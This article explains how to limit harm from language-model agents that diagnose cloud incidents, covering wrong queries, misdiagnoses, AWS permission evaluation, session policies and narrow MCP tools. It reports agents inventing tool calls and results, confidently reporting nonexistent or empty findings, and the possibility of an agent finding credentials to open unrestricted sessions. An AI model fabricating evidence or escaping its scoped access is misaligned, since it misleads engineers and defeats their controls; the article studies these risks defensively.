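# Limiting the harm from AI agents' mistakes in read-only cloud operations

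## What a read-only cloud agent does and how its mistakes cause harm

A cloud operations agent is a language model that uses software tools to answer questions about the computer systems a company rents from a cloud provider. The model calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call, until it has an answer. Companies often use these agents to find out why a service has slowed down or stopped working, which is otherwise the job of an on-call engineer. The agent reads logs (time-stamped lines written by programs), metrics (measurements taken at regular intervals, such as requests per second), configuration (the settings of servers, networks and databases) and sometimes the contents of the databases themselves. A read-only agent is one whose requests should return information and change nothing.

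Language models doing this work sometimes write queries for the wrong data or draw conclusions that the data do not support. When a model invents or misreads something and presents it as fact, the error is usually called a hallucination. Even when engineers cannot rule out such errors, they can limit what an error affects by restricting the agent's permissions, the scope of those permissions (the accounts and data they apply to), and the tools the agent can call. Whether these limits help depends on how a given mistake causes harm.

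### From alert to recommendation

In an invented example, an online shop runs its checkout service in three environments: development, where programmers try things out; staging, a rehearsal copy; and production, which serves customers. Each environment has its own cloud account and runs in two regions, Ireland and Virginia. Checkout records every purchase in an orders database. At 13:40, a configuration change in production in Ireland cuts the orders database's connection limit from 200 to 20. Requests start to queue for a connection. Customers see the page hang and click again, which adds more requests. At 14:00, an alarm fires because a typical checkout now takes four seconds instead of the usual 0.3.

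What happens next depends on the product, but AWS DevOps Agent, sold by Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a reasonable example. According to the product's documentation page *Autonomous incident response*, an investigation can start from a support ticket, from an event that another monitoring system forwards, or manually. The agent first triages an incoming event by comparing it with the investigations already under way, typically over the past 20 minutes, and either links it to one of them or opens a new one. The agent can already make a mistake at this step by linking the checkout alarm to an unrelated investigation, though an operator can undo the link.

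The agent then makes a plan and picks a tool. For the slow checkout, it would probably start with a metrics call, which needs only a metric's name, a region and a time range. Retrieving logs is harder. *StepFly* (2025), which describes a system for automating the troubleshooting guides that on-call engineers follow, notes that most tools take simple parameters, while log retrieval requires the model to write a whole query with filters and often joins between tables. Its evaluation identifies query generation as a primary bottleneck.

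The query returns rows, which the model reads as text. The model may query for more before it settles on a root cause, the fault that produced the symptoms, and makes a recommendation. AWS, which sells such an agent, published a demonstration of a successful run. The agent investigated an alarm about server errors and, in about four minutes, traced them to a database that was refusing writes after a recent code deployment. It posted its analysis to Slack, identified the change responsible, and suggested either adding database capacity or rolling back the change.

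### Wrong queries and wrong conclusions

A wrong query is a request for something other than what the task needs. Suppose the agent wants to know whether checkout has logged any errors. The shop's programs record the seriousness of each log line in a field called "level", but the agent guesses that the field is called "severity". It searches for lines whose "severity" is "error", gets no rows, and reports that checkout logged no errors in the past hour. The logs contain thousands of lines about connection timeouts, none of which the query could have found. The agent could make the same false report by querying staging instead of production, Virginia instead of Ireland, or the wrong hour.

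Some wrong queries return an error that helps the agent correct them. If an agent requests 100,000 rows in CloudWatch Logs Insights, AWS's log search tool, the service returns an error that states the maximum of 10,000. But a query that uses an invented field often produces no error. In the log search of the monitoring company Datadog, customer-defined fields need an @ in front of their names and built-in fields must not have one, and a query that gets this backwards returns no results. AWS's *Boolean, comparison, numeric, datetime, and other functions* describes a function, ispresent, that tests whether a log line has a given field, so an agent can confirm that the field exists before drawing conclusions from its absence.

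*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to silent failures. Twelve models answered ordinary questions through commercial data services, using parameters whose accepted values the services had not fully published. Of 192 complete runs, 94 ended on a response with zero rows. In 41% of those, the model told the user that nothing matching existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. The model tried a different value in 11 of the 94 runs and never recovered a real result. Most answers included some hedge, so it would be too strong to say that the agents blindly reported false negatives. The models were searching for people and companies rather than reading cloud logs, and the researchers are affiliated with the firm whose software connected the models to the services, so the percentages may not carry over. The same mechanism should still apply wherever a service returns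 an empty list for a misinterpreted query.

Unfiltered results can be worse than empty ones, because an agent that sees rows has less reason to suspect a mistake. Li and colleagues also found a service that ignored a badly formatted filter on company size and returned 160,884 records, the same number as with no filter.

A wrong conclusion is a statement about the system that the data do not support, and an agent can reach one even when its queries are correct. In the checkout example, the agent may correctly retrieve the number of requests and the response time, see both climb from 13:45, and report that a surge of traffic has slowed the service. But the extra traffic comes from customers clicking again on a page that was already slow, so the agent has reported an effect as the cause.

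Something very similar happened in a real incident at the monitoring company Grafana Labs, described in its *Knowledge Graph as context for LLMs* (2026). A customer had begun to put large, nearly unique chunks of text into a field that the log system indexes. The index outgrew its servers' memory, so the servers kept restarting and searches slowed. The oversized index also made the customer's own searches heavy, and these many heavy searches were the most conspicuous thing in the data when the alarm fired. Grafana Labs replayed the incident 16 times with an agent that had only the raw data. In 10 runs, the agent blamed the searches and concluded that the system was recovering by itself. This shows how an agent can misdiagnose a problem even when its data is accurate. The count doesn't estimate how often agents misdiagnose in general, because the company was testing its own product against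 this baseline on a single incident, which it had picked because it should suit the product.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell et al., 2026) sorts failures of diagnosis into 16 types. Three matter most here: fabricated evidence (an alert or log line that does not exist), confused provenance (blaming the component where the symptom appeared) and spurious causal attribution (a causal link that neither the alerts nor the system's structure supports). A conclusion can also be wrong because it is vague. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test set of cloud incidents, a model correctly named file upload as the affected function but blamed a generic "backend service, API, or database" problem. The actual cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the component that spreads traffic over servers. The model still got high marks from automatic scoring, which counted words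 in common with the right answer.

The two kinds of mistake call for different remedies, and some evidence suggests that misreading is the larger problem. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 failed runs of an agent that diagnoses recurring incidents in production cloud services, and identified the first error in each run from which the agent did not recover. That error was a misreading of a tool's output in 33.3% of the runs, invented information in 9.5%, and a malformed tool call in none. The malformed-call category covers only formally invalid calls, so a well-formed query about the wrong field would be counted in another category. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it shows how failures divide among types of error, not how often the agent fails.

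### Identities, permissions and scope

Cloud providers decide whether to allow each request an agent makes. *How IAM works* describes AWS's system for this, Identity and Access Management (IAM). Other providers use similar components under other names.

| Term | Meaning | In the checkout example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The person or program that makes a request | The agent |
| Role | A cloud identity with its own permissions, which a person or program can take on temporarily | "Checkout investigator" in the production account |
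| Policy | A document that sets the permissions of an identity or a resource | Permission to read checkout's logs, metrics and settings |
| Action | The operation that the request names | Search log lines |
| Resource | The object on which the action operates | Checkout's log store |
| Condition | A further test that the request must pass | The region is Ireland |

AWS denies every request unless a policy allows it, and it has rules for combining policies when several apply. Policies can be quite specific. AWS's sample policies for its agent list individual actions and limit them to particular regions and to resources with a certain name or label.

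The standard vocabulary doesn't distinguish reading configuration from reading stored data. AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* sorts actions into List, Read, Tagging, Write and Permissions management. The Read level includes both the action that returns a storage container's region and the action that returns the files inside it, so a "read-only" agent may or may not be able to see customers' data. To diagnose the slow checkout, the agent needs the orders database's connection limit, which is a setting, but not the orders themselves, which include names and addresses. Logs don't fit neatly into either category, because they contain whatever the programmers chose to write there.

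Least privilege means giving an identity only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. This is hard to apply to an investigation because nobody knows beforehand where the fault lies. AWS warns that if access is too narrow, the agent may miss root causes in supporting infrastructure outside its boundaries. For example, a role that covers checkout's servers but not the orders database's settings would let the agent see the queue but not the limit that causes it. A narrower role therefore reduces what a mistake can affect, but may make a wrong conclusion more likely.

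The blast radius of a mistake is everything it can affect before a new authorization is required. Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that the blast radius follows from an agent's effective capabilities, and that a warning in the prompt removes none of them. For example, an agent with a role in all three accounts can still query staging even if its instructions are to look only at production.

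Narrowing the agent's scope can also expose its mistakes. If the agent's role covers all three environments and both regions, a query sent to staging by mistake returns healthy logs, and the agent reports that all is well. If the role covers only production in Ireland, the same query is refused, which exposes the mistake. A narrower scope doesn't expose the invented "severity" field, because that query stays within the permitted bounds and still returns nothing.

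### Four routes to harm

Reading costs money and takes up capacity. CloudWatch charges by the amount of data a log query scans, so an agent that searches a year of logs when it needs an hour scans 8,760 times as much data as necessary, if log volume is steady. Usage is hard to predict even when the agent makes no mistake. In Grafana Labs' test, identical runs took between 13 and 31 queries and cost from $0.56 to $1.26. The load on a system can do more harm than the expense. If the agent inspects the orders database directly, its query occupies one of the 20 remaining connections, and a slow query keeps a customer waiting. An access policy determines whether a request may run but is poorly suited to limiting its size. The tool that builds the query can limit its size, and the database can cut off a query that runs too long. AWS also documents a CloudWatch command that estimates how many bytes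 a query would scan without running it.

Disclosure begins when a query returns more than the task requires, such as complete orders instead of a count. The data enter the model's context and can then appear in its output. AWS's agent sends its findings to the ticket that started the investigation, and people without access to the orders database may be able to read that ticket. When an operator opens a support case, the product also automatically shares the relevant metrics, logs and traces with AWS's support engineers. Permissions can prevent the agent from reading the data at all. Once a query has run, the remaining defences are to strip sensitive values from the results and to control who sees the agent's output.

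An unintended change happens when an agent that should only read has permission to write, or when an operation that looks like a read has a side effect. For example, the agent might try to restart the orders database to see whether the queue clears. Permissions are most effective against this kind of mistake, because AWS refuses the restart if the agent's role doesn't allow it, however confident the model is. But roles for investigation are seldom purely read-only. AWS's agent, for instance, needs a small write permission to create support cases so that it can escalate problems to human support.

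The remaining way the agent can cause harm is by misleading whoever acts on its conclusions. Suppose it wrongly blames a slow checkout on a surge of traffic, and an engineer responds by adding servers. Each server opens more connections to a database that accepts only 20, so the queue grows. The engineer acts with an engineer's permissions, so the agent's own role doesn't limit the damage. Another agent could also act on the mistake. AWS says that its agent can produce instructions for other agents, such as code changes for the company's coding agent, Kiro. A false conclusion can also cause harm by leading the agent to recommend no action, as in the Grafana runs where the agent thought the system was recovering.

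Restricting the agent's access does not prevent this kind of harm, even if the agent has no access. Grafana Labs once accidentally started an agent without any query tools. The agent invented tool calls and their results, including a table of measurements, and based a confident diagnosis on them. This was a single run on an older model, but it is still a useful extreme case.

A check between the diagnosis and the action can catch a false conclusion. An engineer who sees the query next to the claim "no errors" might notice the wrong field, and an approval step can hold back a second agent until someone has looked. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes building part of the check into the software around the model. Each piece of required evidence would have a status: found, searched for without a match, lookup failed, or out of date. If anything essential were missing, the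 agent would have to name it and either withhold its conclusion or hand the case to a person. Whether an empty search counts as proof of absence would depend on how completely the source covers the question. Song illustrates the method with constructed cases and reports no controlled experiment with a named model, so how much the method would reduce false diagnoses is unknown. It would also need a rule to catch the "severity" query, which the software would record as a successful search with no match.

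## What cloud permissions can and cannot guarantee

When an agent asks AWS to search a log or restart a server, AWS software allows or denies the request based on written policies and facts about the request, such as who sent it and which region it is for. AWS has no information about what the agent is trying to find out.

### How AWS decides on a request

Several policies usually apply to one request, and different people write them. Suppose the shop's engineers create the "Checkout investigator" role in the production account, the security team limits every role meant for an agent, and the program running the agent narrows the role further at the start of each investigation.

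| Policy | Effect | In the checkout example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | Grants permissions to a role | The role may read all logs, metrics and settings in the production account |
| Permissions boundary | Caps what a role's identity policy can grant | Roles for agents may only read |
| Session policy | Narrows a role for one temporary session | This investigation may search only the logs of checkout and the orders database |
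| Service control policy | Caps what the identities in an organization's accounts can do | Nobody may use regions other than Ireland and Virginia |
| Resource control policy | Caps what anyone can do to the resources in those accounts | Outsiders may not read the shop's stored files |
| Resource-based policy | Grants access from the resource's side | A storage container names the roles that may read it |

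AWS first searches all the applicable policies for an explicit deny, which is a statement that forbids the request (AWS, 2025). If it finds one, it refuses the request, whatever the other policies allow. Otherwise, it checks the organization-wide policies, the identity policy, the permissions boundary and the session policy, and refuses the request as soon as one of them fails to allow it. AWS calls this an implicit deny, meaning that the request lacks a required permission but no policy explicitly forbids it. AWS checks resource-based policies after the organization-wide ones, and they can grant access that a later check would have withheld.

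If the agent asks to search checkout's logs in Ireland, the search runs because every layer allows it and no policy forbids it. The identity policy covers the whole account, so it also allows a search of the payroll logs, but the session policy stops that search. A request to restart the orders database fails because the identity policy doesn't allow it. If an engineer later adds the restart permission to the role by mistake, the permissions boundary still stops the restart.

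However, if the program doesn't attach a session policy, AWS creates a default one that removes no permissions, and the agent gets everything the role allows. The investigation would look normal, so the shop might not notice until the agent had searched something it shouldn't.

### Effective permissions as a set

An identity's effective permissions are what it can do once AWS has combined all the policies that apply. It helps to treat each policy as a set of requests, where a request is an action on a resource under certain conditions. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes permissions boundaries and organization-wide policies as intersections with the identity policy, and session policies work in the same way. For a role that no resource-based policy mentions, the effective permissions E are:

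E = (I ∩ B ∩ S ∩ O) − D

Here, I is the set of requests the identity policy allows, B the set within the permissions boundary, S the set the session policy allows, and O the set the organization-wide policies allow. D contains every request that any of these policies explicitly denies. If there is no permissions boundary, B contains all requests, and the same goes for S if there is no session policy.

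Even if the identity policy is unchanged, adding a boundary or a session policy can therefore only shrink E, and removing one can enlarge it. An engineer who reads only the identity policy can't tell what the agent can do, only the most that policy could grant.

Resource-based policies complicate this because they add permissions. Let P be the set of requests that such a policy allows. Within one account, an identity usually needs a grant from only one side, so AWS takes the union of I and P. What happens next depends on how the policy identifies the agent. If it names the agent's role, the boundary and the session policy still apply:

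E = ((I ∪ P) ∩ B ∩ S ∩ O) − D

If it names the temporary session itself, the grant bypasses both of them:

E = (((I ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ P) ∩ O) − D

An engineer could also easily bypass the boundary and the session policy by accident. Suppose the shop copies the old logs of every production service to a storage container in the same account, and the container's policy admits any identity whose role is "Checkout investigator". AWS doesn't apply the boundary or the session policy to a grant in this form, even though a human reader would take it to mean the same as naming the role directly. The agent can therefore read the archived logs of every service if one of its tools can make the call, although its session policy mentions only checkout and the orders database.

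An explicit deny closes this gap, because AWS checks for denials before it checks for grants. The shop could deny reads of the archive in the role's identity policy. For data that an agent must never read, an explicit deny is safer than relying on the absence of a grant.

For some resources, a grant in the identity policy isn't enough. The policy on an encryption key, for example, must itself allow access. When the identity and the resource belong to different accounts, both accounts normally have to allow the request.

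Other systems don't combine permissions by the AWS formula, but like AWS, they all make the access decision outside the model. Microsoft's Azure adds up the roles that an identity holds on a resource and on the groups and subscriptions above it. Azure also has denials that override those roles, but customers generally can't write denials directly. It separates operations on settings from operations on stored data, so its general Reader role can show how a storage account is configured without showing the files inside. Google Cloud also passes grants down from organizations and folders to projects and resources, but customers can write denials that override those grants and set boundaries on the resources an identity can reach. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, has only additive rules in its standard role-based access control, so an administrator narrows an agent's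 access by leaving grants out or by confining them to one namespace, a named partition of the system.

### Session policies and short-lived credentials

To take on a role, a program calls AWS's Security Token Service and receives temporary credentials to sign its requests. It can attach a session policy to that call. In an example on AWS's security blog, a program takes on a data role for 3,600 seconds and attaches AWS's general read-only policy. The session can't delete files even if the role can. AWS suggests doing this separately for each tool the agent calls, so that a company can narrow one role as needed instead of creating a role for every tool. Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* describes the same mechanism in AWS DevOps Agent, for changes an operator has approved.

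Ordinary code has to choose and attach the session policy. If the model could choose it, it might mistakenly pick one that is too broad, and only the role's own permissions would then limit the session. The model also shouldn't be able to reach the credentials that open the session, because an agent with a command line on the same machine might find them and start a new session without the policy. AWS warns that an agent with a general-purpose tool such as a command line can bypass the servers meant to mediate its access.

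Companies that use an off-the-shelf coding assistant often can't change how it obtains credentials while it runs. But they can choose a role in its configuration, and their security teams can put a permissions boundary on that role or set organization-wide limits. AWS reports that developers often give such assistants their own administrator credentials. Administrator permissions were tolerable when a person decided what to delete, but an agent can make thousands of calls in seconds.

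Short-lived credentials limit how long an agent can act only if someone must approve each new session. If the agent's software renews the session automatically, expiry limits how long a leaked credential works but not how long the agent has access.

### What the limits remove in the checkout example

CloudWatch stores logs in containers called log groups, typically one or more for each service. Suppose the shop has 500 log groups, with 100 in development, 150 in staging and 250 in production. Of the production groups, 150 are in Ireland and 100 are in Virginia. The agent starts with an account-wide read role in each of the three accounts, and the shop then adds one limit at a time.

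| Limit added | Mechanism | Log groups the agent can search | Log groups the agent can list |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | A read role in each account | 500 | 500 |
| Production only | No role in the other two accounts | 250 | 250 |
| Ireland only | A condition on the region | 150 | 150 |
| Names starting with "checkout-" or "orders-db-" | A pattern for the resource | 12 | 150 |
| One-hour session | Credentials that expire | 12, for one hour | 150, for one hour |

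The limits reduce the number of searchable log groups from 500 to 12. AWS would now reject a search sent to staging, to Virginia or to the payroll service. Standing access to all 500 groups for 30 days would give the agent 360,000 log-group-hours in which to make a mistake, while one session gives it 12. These figures measure opportunity rather than harm, since a single log group full of customer addresses could matter more than the other 499.

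During a one-hour session, the agent can still search a year of checkout's logs if CloudWatch has kept them. The session's expiry also doesn't prevent a mistake the agent makes in the first minute.

The name pattern must match the format of CloudWatch's resource identifiers. According to AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon CloudWatch Logs*, a log group's identifier contains its region, account and name, so a single pattern can specify all three. A policy can restrict the actions for searching a group with such a pattern or with a condition on the group's tags, the labels that customers attach to resources. But GetLogEvents, which retrieves log entries in sequence, applies to log streams, the subdivisions of a group. AWS's *Using identity-based policies (IAM policies) for CloudWatch Logs* shows how to extend the pattern to all the streams in a group. Without this extension,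 the policy would block GetLogEvents but still allow searches.

Narrowing by name also requires a guess about the fault, and an engineer writing the policy before the incident might have left out the orders database's log groups. The shop could let the agent request a wider session and have a person decide on each request. The limit would then slow the investigation but wouldn't permanently hide the cause.

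### Requests that cannot be narrowed to one resource

The name limit lets the agent search only 12 log groups, but it can still list 150. Permission for DescribeLogGroups, the action that lists them, can't be restricted to individual log groups, so the call returns the account's log groups, including those the agent can't search. The shop could withhold this permission, but then the agent would need to get the exact names from somewhere else. Permission to list the account's recent log searches can't be restricted to one log group either.

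The same restriction undermines an example that AWS has published for its own agent. One version of its guide to limiting the agent's access includes a policy for Amazon EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual servers, which it calls instances. The policy allows the actions DescribeInstances and DescribeInstanceStatus only if the resource has the tag "Environment" with the value "production". AWS says this limits the agent to instances with that tag.

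AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon EC2*, the company's reference on what policies can restrict, indicates that tag conditions do not work for either action. It lists no resource type for them, and the only condition specific to them is the region. Tag conditions do work for some related actions, such as DescribeInstanceAttribute, which reads one attribute of a single instance. But a DescribeInstances request is for a list, so AWS has no single instance whose tag it could compare with "production".

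The policy would therefore probably block the whole list rather than filter it. When a condition requires a value to equal "production" and the request carries no such value, AWS treats the condition as unmet, so the statement grants nothing. Unless another policy allows the call, AWS refuses it, and the agent can't list even the production instances. This inference from AWS's rules is untested, but one call under the policy would settle it.

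Other AWS documentation fits this reading. AWS's instructions for giving people control over instances with a particular tag allow the describe actions in a separate statement from the one with the tag condition. AWS's *Example policies to control access the Amazon EC2 API* notes that a policy must use a wildcard, meaning all resources, for actions that can't be restricted to individual ones. Naming a particular instance instead wouldn't help, because AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon services* warns that a statement allows no access if it pairs an action with a resource type the action doesn't support.

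The faulty policy is too strict, which is inconvenient but safe until someone tries to fix it. An engineer who sees the refusals may delete the condition or attach a general read policy, and either change lets the agent list every instance in the account. If the account also contains staging servers, the agent can mistake one for a production server, while the engineer may believe that the tags still separate the two.

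A denial based on the same tag would fail more dangerously. If a policy allowed DescribeInstances everywhere but denied it where "Environment" equals "staging", the denial's condition would never be met, for the same reason as before, and the agent would see the staging instances. The checkout shop avoids this problem because each environment has its own account, and a role in the production account doesn't list servers in the others. A company that keeps all its environments in one account would have to filter the list in the agent's tool, after AWS returns it.

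### Why the bound holds even when the model is wrong

The main argument for permissions is that they limit what a mistake can affect, however often the model makes mistakes. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) base a similar argument on computer security, which traditionally relies on components that behave predictably. Training a model never to do something can make that action unlikely but can't rule it out, because the model's behaviour depends on its input and may vary even when the input is the same. A permission check outside the model always returns the same result for the same request and policies.

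Small error rates add up over many requests. Suppose an agent makes 20 requests per investigation, which is within the range Grafana Labs saw in its test, and 1% of its requests are ones it was told never to make. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one forbidden request in 15 investigations (300 requests) is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. With a model that errs a tenth as often, the chance is still about 26%. In both cases, none of the forbidden requests succeed if they are outside the agent's effective permissions.

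Let L(r) be the direct loss that a request r causes if AWS carries it out. The loss from a single request can't exceed the largest L(r) among the requests in E. This bound doesn't depend on the model's error rate, so a better model makes harmful requests rarer without lowering the bound. Shrinking E reduces the most harm that any one request can do. The total loss can still grow with the number of requests, so the bound does little to limit the loss from an agent that repeats a permitted but expensive search a thousand times.

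AWS says in its security post that a company must assume an agent can do anything its permissions allow, and should set those permissions according to the damage it could accept if the agent acted outside its intended use. In AWS's example, an agent assigned to delete temporary files mistakes production data for temporary files and deletes it. Under a read-only role, the agent could make the same mistake, but AWS would refuse the deletion. The example is hypothetical and AWS is describing its own product, so the post isn't evidence of how often such mistakes happen, but the argument for limiting permissions doesn't depend on their frequency.

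The guarantee depends on the policies being right. People make mistakes when they write them, as the EC2 example shows, and AWS enforces a mistaken policy just as reliably as a correct one. Such mistakes weaken the guarantee, but it is still more reliable than the model itself, because an engineer can inspect and test a policy before the agent starts, and the result will hold until someone changes a policy or a resource. A hundred successful runs of a model don't establish what it will do on the next one. AWS recommends regular audits because developers tend to add permissions as an agent gains tools and seldom remove the ones it no longer needs.

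The guarantee also applies to credentials rather than to the agent itself. If the agent can reach a developer's administrator credentials as well as its own role, it can do everything the developer can, and an audit of the agent's role would not reveal this.

A harder objection is that shrinking E can raise the error rate, since an agent that can't read the orders database's settings is less likely to find the lowered connection limit. The bound on direct effects still holds, because it applies at any error rate. But total harm could rise if the agent's false diagnoses led engineers to make damaging changes, so the narrowest role isn't necessarily the safest overall. This problem comes mainly from restrictions on reading, which can remove evidence the agent needs, because an agent can usually diagnose a fault without changing anything.

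### What the check leaves out

AWS checks the identity, the action, the resource and some conditions. For StartQuery, the action that begins a log search, the only condition listed in the CloudWatch reference is a tag on the log group. AWS also has general conditions, such as the region, but none of them examine the text of the search, its fields or the period it covers. A search on the invented field "severity" has the same identity, action and log group as the correct search on "level", so AWS allows both.

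Christodorescu and colleagues call this a semantic gap. Fixed rules work best at an interface where the meaning of an operation is visible. Rules about individual clicks and keystrokes break easily, and rules written at too high a level may be impossible to enforce. Cloud permissions are well suited to separating reading from restarting, which are different actions, but poorly suited to separating relevant searches from irrelevant ones, which are the same action in CloudWatch.

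AWS can refuse an agent's requests, but it can't stop the agent from giving an engineer a wrong conclusion. Christodorescu and colleagues' argument for enforcement outside the model therefore applies only to what the agent does to the cloud system.

Permissions can still help the agent catch its own errors if they let it check its work. CloudWatch's GetLogGroupFields action returns the fields found in a log group and the percentage of entries that contain each one. With one call, the agent would probably see that "level" is common and "severity" is absent. An engineer who allowed searches but left this action out because searching doesn't strictly need it would reduce exposure very little and remove an easy way to detect the mistake.

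Prompt instructions can cover much of what permissions can't. For example, the shop could tell the agent to confirm that a field exists before reporting that there were no errors, or to start with the hour before the alarm, neither of which an AWS policy can require. But the model has to interpret the instruction and apply it at the right moment, so even a clear instruction only makes the desired behaviour more likely.

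The model also reads an instruction alongside tool documentation, log lines and earlier results, some of which may lead it to act differently. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents can't simply ignore every instruction they find during a task, because they learn how to use a tool by reading its documentation. Current agents also have difficulty establishing where an instruction came from. If an agent is told to look only at production but reads a log line about a similar error in staging, it may decide that staging is relevant. Without a role in the staging account, it still can't get any data from there.

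The shop should therefore put a limit in a policy whenever it can express the limit as an action, a resource or a supported condition. "Use only production" belongs in the policy, even if the prompt repeats it so that the agent doesn't waste requests. "Check the field name" has to go in the prompt or the tool's code, because AWS will always accept the wrong field.

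## Narrow tools, query checks and limits on cost and load

The code of the tool that sends a search can check whether the search is on "severity" or "level", which a cloud policy can't do. The model fills in the tool's parameters, the code turns them into a request, and the cloud provider then checks the permissions. Many companies connect agents to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A program called an MCP server provides the tools. The agent's software, called the client, shows the model each tool's name, description and parameters, and passes the model's calls to the server.

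### Three tools for one question

Suppose the agent has to find out whether checkout logged any errors in production in Ireland between 13:00 and 14:00. The shop could give it one of three tools.

The broadest kind of tool is a general command line. AWS's *Understanding the MCP Server tools* describes one called call_aws, which can run most of AWS's more than 15,000 operations. To query logs with it, the model has to choose the operation, region, log group and time range, and then write the query.

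A free-form query tool performs one kind of operation but accepts any query text. For example, the shop could write a tool called search_logs that always searches the production account in Ireland, so that the model supplies only the query and the times.

A typed function accepts a few values and no query text. The shop's count_errors function would take a service, a start time and an end time. The service must come from a fixed list, and the period can't exceed three hours. The function's code supplies the account, the region, the log group and the condition that "level" is "error".

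The table assumes that the agent's role is broad enough to permit every request.

| Wrong request | Command line | Free-form query | Typed function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the orders database | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Search staging, or Virginia | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Filter on "severity" | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Search a whole year | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
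| Search the wrong service | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Search the wrong hour | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Even a command line rejects some mistakes. AWS advertises "hallucination protection" in an older MCP server, which runs only valid AWS commands. This stops an invented command but not a valid command aimed at the wrong place. The same server defaults to Virginia if neither the request nor the configuration specifies a region, and AWS's sample configuration also sets Virginia. An agent that needs logs from Ireland but omits the region could therefore search Virginia's logs without seeing an error. With the newer server, a company can configure several sets of credentials and let the model choose one for each request, so the model could also choose the wrong account.

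The typed function count_errors still accepts the wrong hour. If the model confuses Irish summer time with UTC, the period it passes is an hour off but still valid.

Narrow tools make the agent less flexible. If count_errors returns 4,000, the agent needs to read the messages, find out when the errors began and check whether other services had the same problem. It also needs to find out that someone changed the orders database's connection limit at 13:40. Each of these steps requires another function, which the shop has to think of before the incident. The number of queries that Grafana Labs' agent made for a single fault suggests how many functions the shop might need.

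KodeKloud's *Least Privilege for AI Agents, Securing kubectl, Terraform, and Cloud CLIs* recommends never giving an agent a tool that takes a free-form command or a raw query. The training company contrasts a tool that runs any Kubernetes command with one that can only restart a named program in an approved namespace. The advice suits actions like restarting, because a company can list the few changes it wants an agent to make. It is too strict for diagnosis, because which queries are useful depends on the fault. The shop would probably do better with typed functions for common queries and a checked query tool for the rest.

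A typed function also moves the risk of a wrong query from the model to the programmer. If the programmer writes "severity" in count_errors, every call will report zero errors. The programmer can catch this by testing the function on logs known to contain errors, but has to repeat the test whenever the log format of the shop's programs changes.

### Checks before a query runs

Every MCP tool has an input schema, a formal description of its parameters and their types. *Tools* (2026), a section of the Model Context Protocol standard, requires servers to validate all inputs. For count_errors, the schema can list the permitted services, so validation rejects "checkout-prod" if the correct name is "checkout". Under the standard, the model should see this error so that it can correct the value and try again. Schema validation catches far fewer mistakes in a free-form tool. BigQuery is Google's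 service for querying large tables in SQL, the standard database language. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, BigQuery's execute_sql tool requires a project and a query, both plain text, so any query has the right type.

To check the query itself, the tool needs a parser, which breaks the text into its parts. Code can then refuse a query that lacks a date filter or names a forbidden table. *Self-hosted vs Google's official BigQuery MCP server*, which argues for running one's own server, describes one that lists the permitted tables and rejects queries naming any others before they reach BigQuery. Permissions can impose a similar restriction, but the list in the tool still applies if someone later adds permissions to the agent's role.

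A parser can also catch invented fields if it has a list of the fields that exist. For CloudWatch, search_logs could get this list by calling GetLogGroupFields before every search, instead of relying on the model to call it. It should probably warn about an unknown field rather than refuse the search, because some fields appear only when something goes wrong, and their absence can be informative.

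An allowlist permits only the operations on its list. It would stop a restart, but it can't separate good log searches from bad ones because they all use the same operation.

In a dry run, the service checks a query without running it. BigQuery returns an error if the query is invalid and otherwise estimates how many bytes it would process. In Google's tool, the dry run is an optional parameter that is off by default, so the model decides whether to use it. To enforce a size limit, the shop would need its own code to perform the dry run first and reject any query with too large an estimate.

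| Check | Invalid query | Expensive query | Valid but mistaken query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | Catches missing or malformed parameters | Only if the schema limits size | Only values outside a fixed list |
| Parser | Catches bad syntax | Catches some, such as a missing date filter | Only forbidden tables or unknown fields |
| Allowlist of operations | Catches unknown operations | No | Only if it needs a forbidden operation |
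| Dry run | Yes | Yes, if code enforces a limit | No |
| Required time range | Catches a missing range | Yes, if the range is short and reduces the scan | No |
| Row limit | No | Limits the output, not the scan | No |

Row limits can themselves cause mistakes. Google's BigQuery tools return at most 3,000 rows, according to Google Cloud's *Use the BigQuery MCP server*. If an agent retrieves error lines and counts them itself, it may report 3,000 errors when there were 40,000. Counting the errors in the query avoids this, and a tool can also mark a result as cut short.

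None of these checks compares the query with the question the agent is trying to answer, so valid but mistaken queries mostly get through. The tool can make them easier to notice afterwards. MCP lets a tool define a structure for its results, which the server must then follow. The shop could require search_logs to return the account, region and period it searched, how many lines it examined, and how many of those contained the field in the filter. A result of "0 matches in 48,000 lines, none of which contains severity" is much harder to misread than an empty list. The model could still ignore it, but an engineer reviewing the diagnosis would see the problem.

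### Read-only switches and labels

An MCP server can label a tool with readOnlyHint to indicate that the tool doesn't modify its environment. The label defaults to false. Client software can use it to decide when to ask a person for confirmation, for example by running read-only tools immediately and asking before it runs the others.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol point out in a blog post (2026) that a server can set the readOnlyHint label to true and delete files anyway. Clients must therefore distrust the label unless they trust the server. Many servers don't label their tools, and clients differ in how strictly they treat unlabelled tools.

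An accurate read-only label also doesn't show whether a query is sensible or how much data it will scan. If the client skips confirmation for every read-only tool, nobody reviews a search over a year of data before it runs.

Third-party labels can be wrong too. PolicyLayer's *AWS API MCP Server*, a vendor's guide to AWS's older server, classifies suggest_aws_commands as destructive and recommends blocking it, although the tool only proposes commands. The guide classifies call_aws, which executes commands and can delete things, as a read operation and recommends allowing up to 60 calls a minute.

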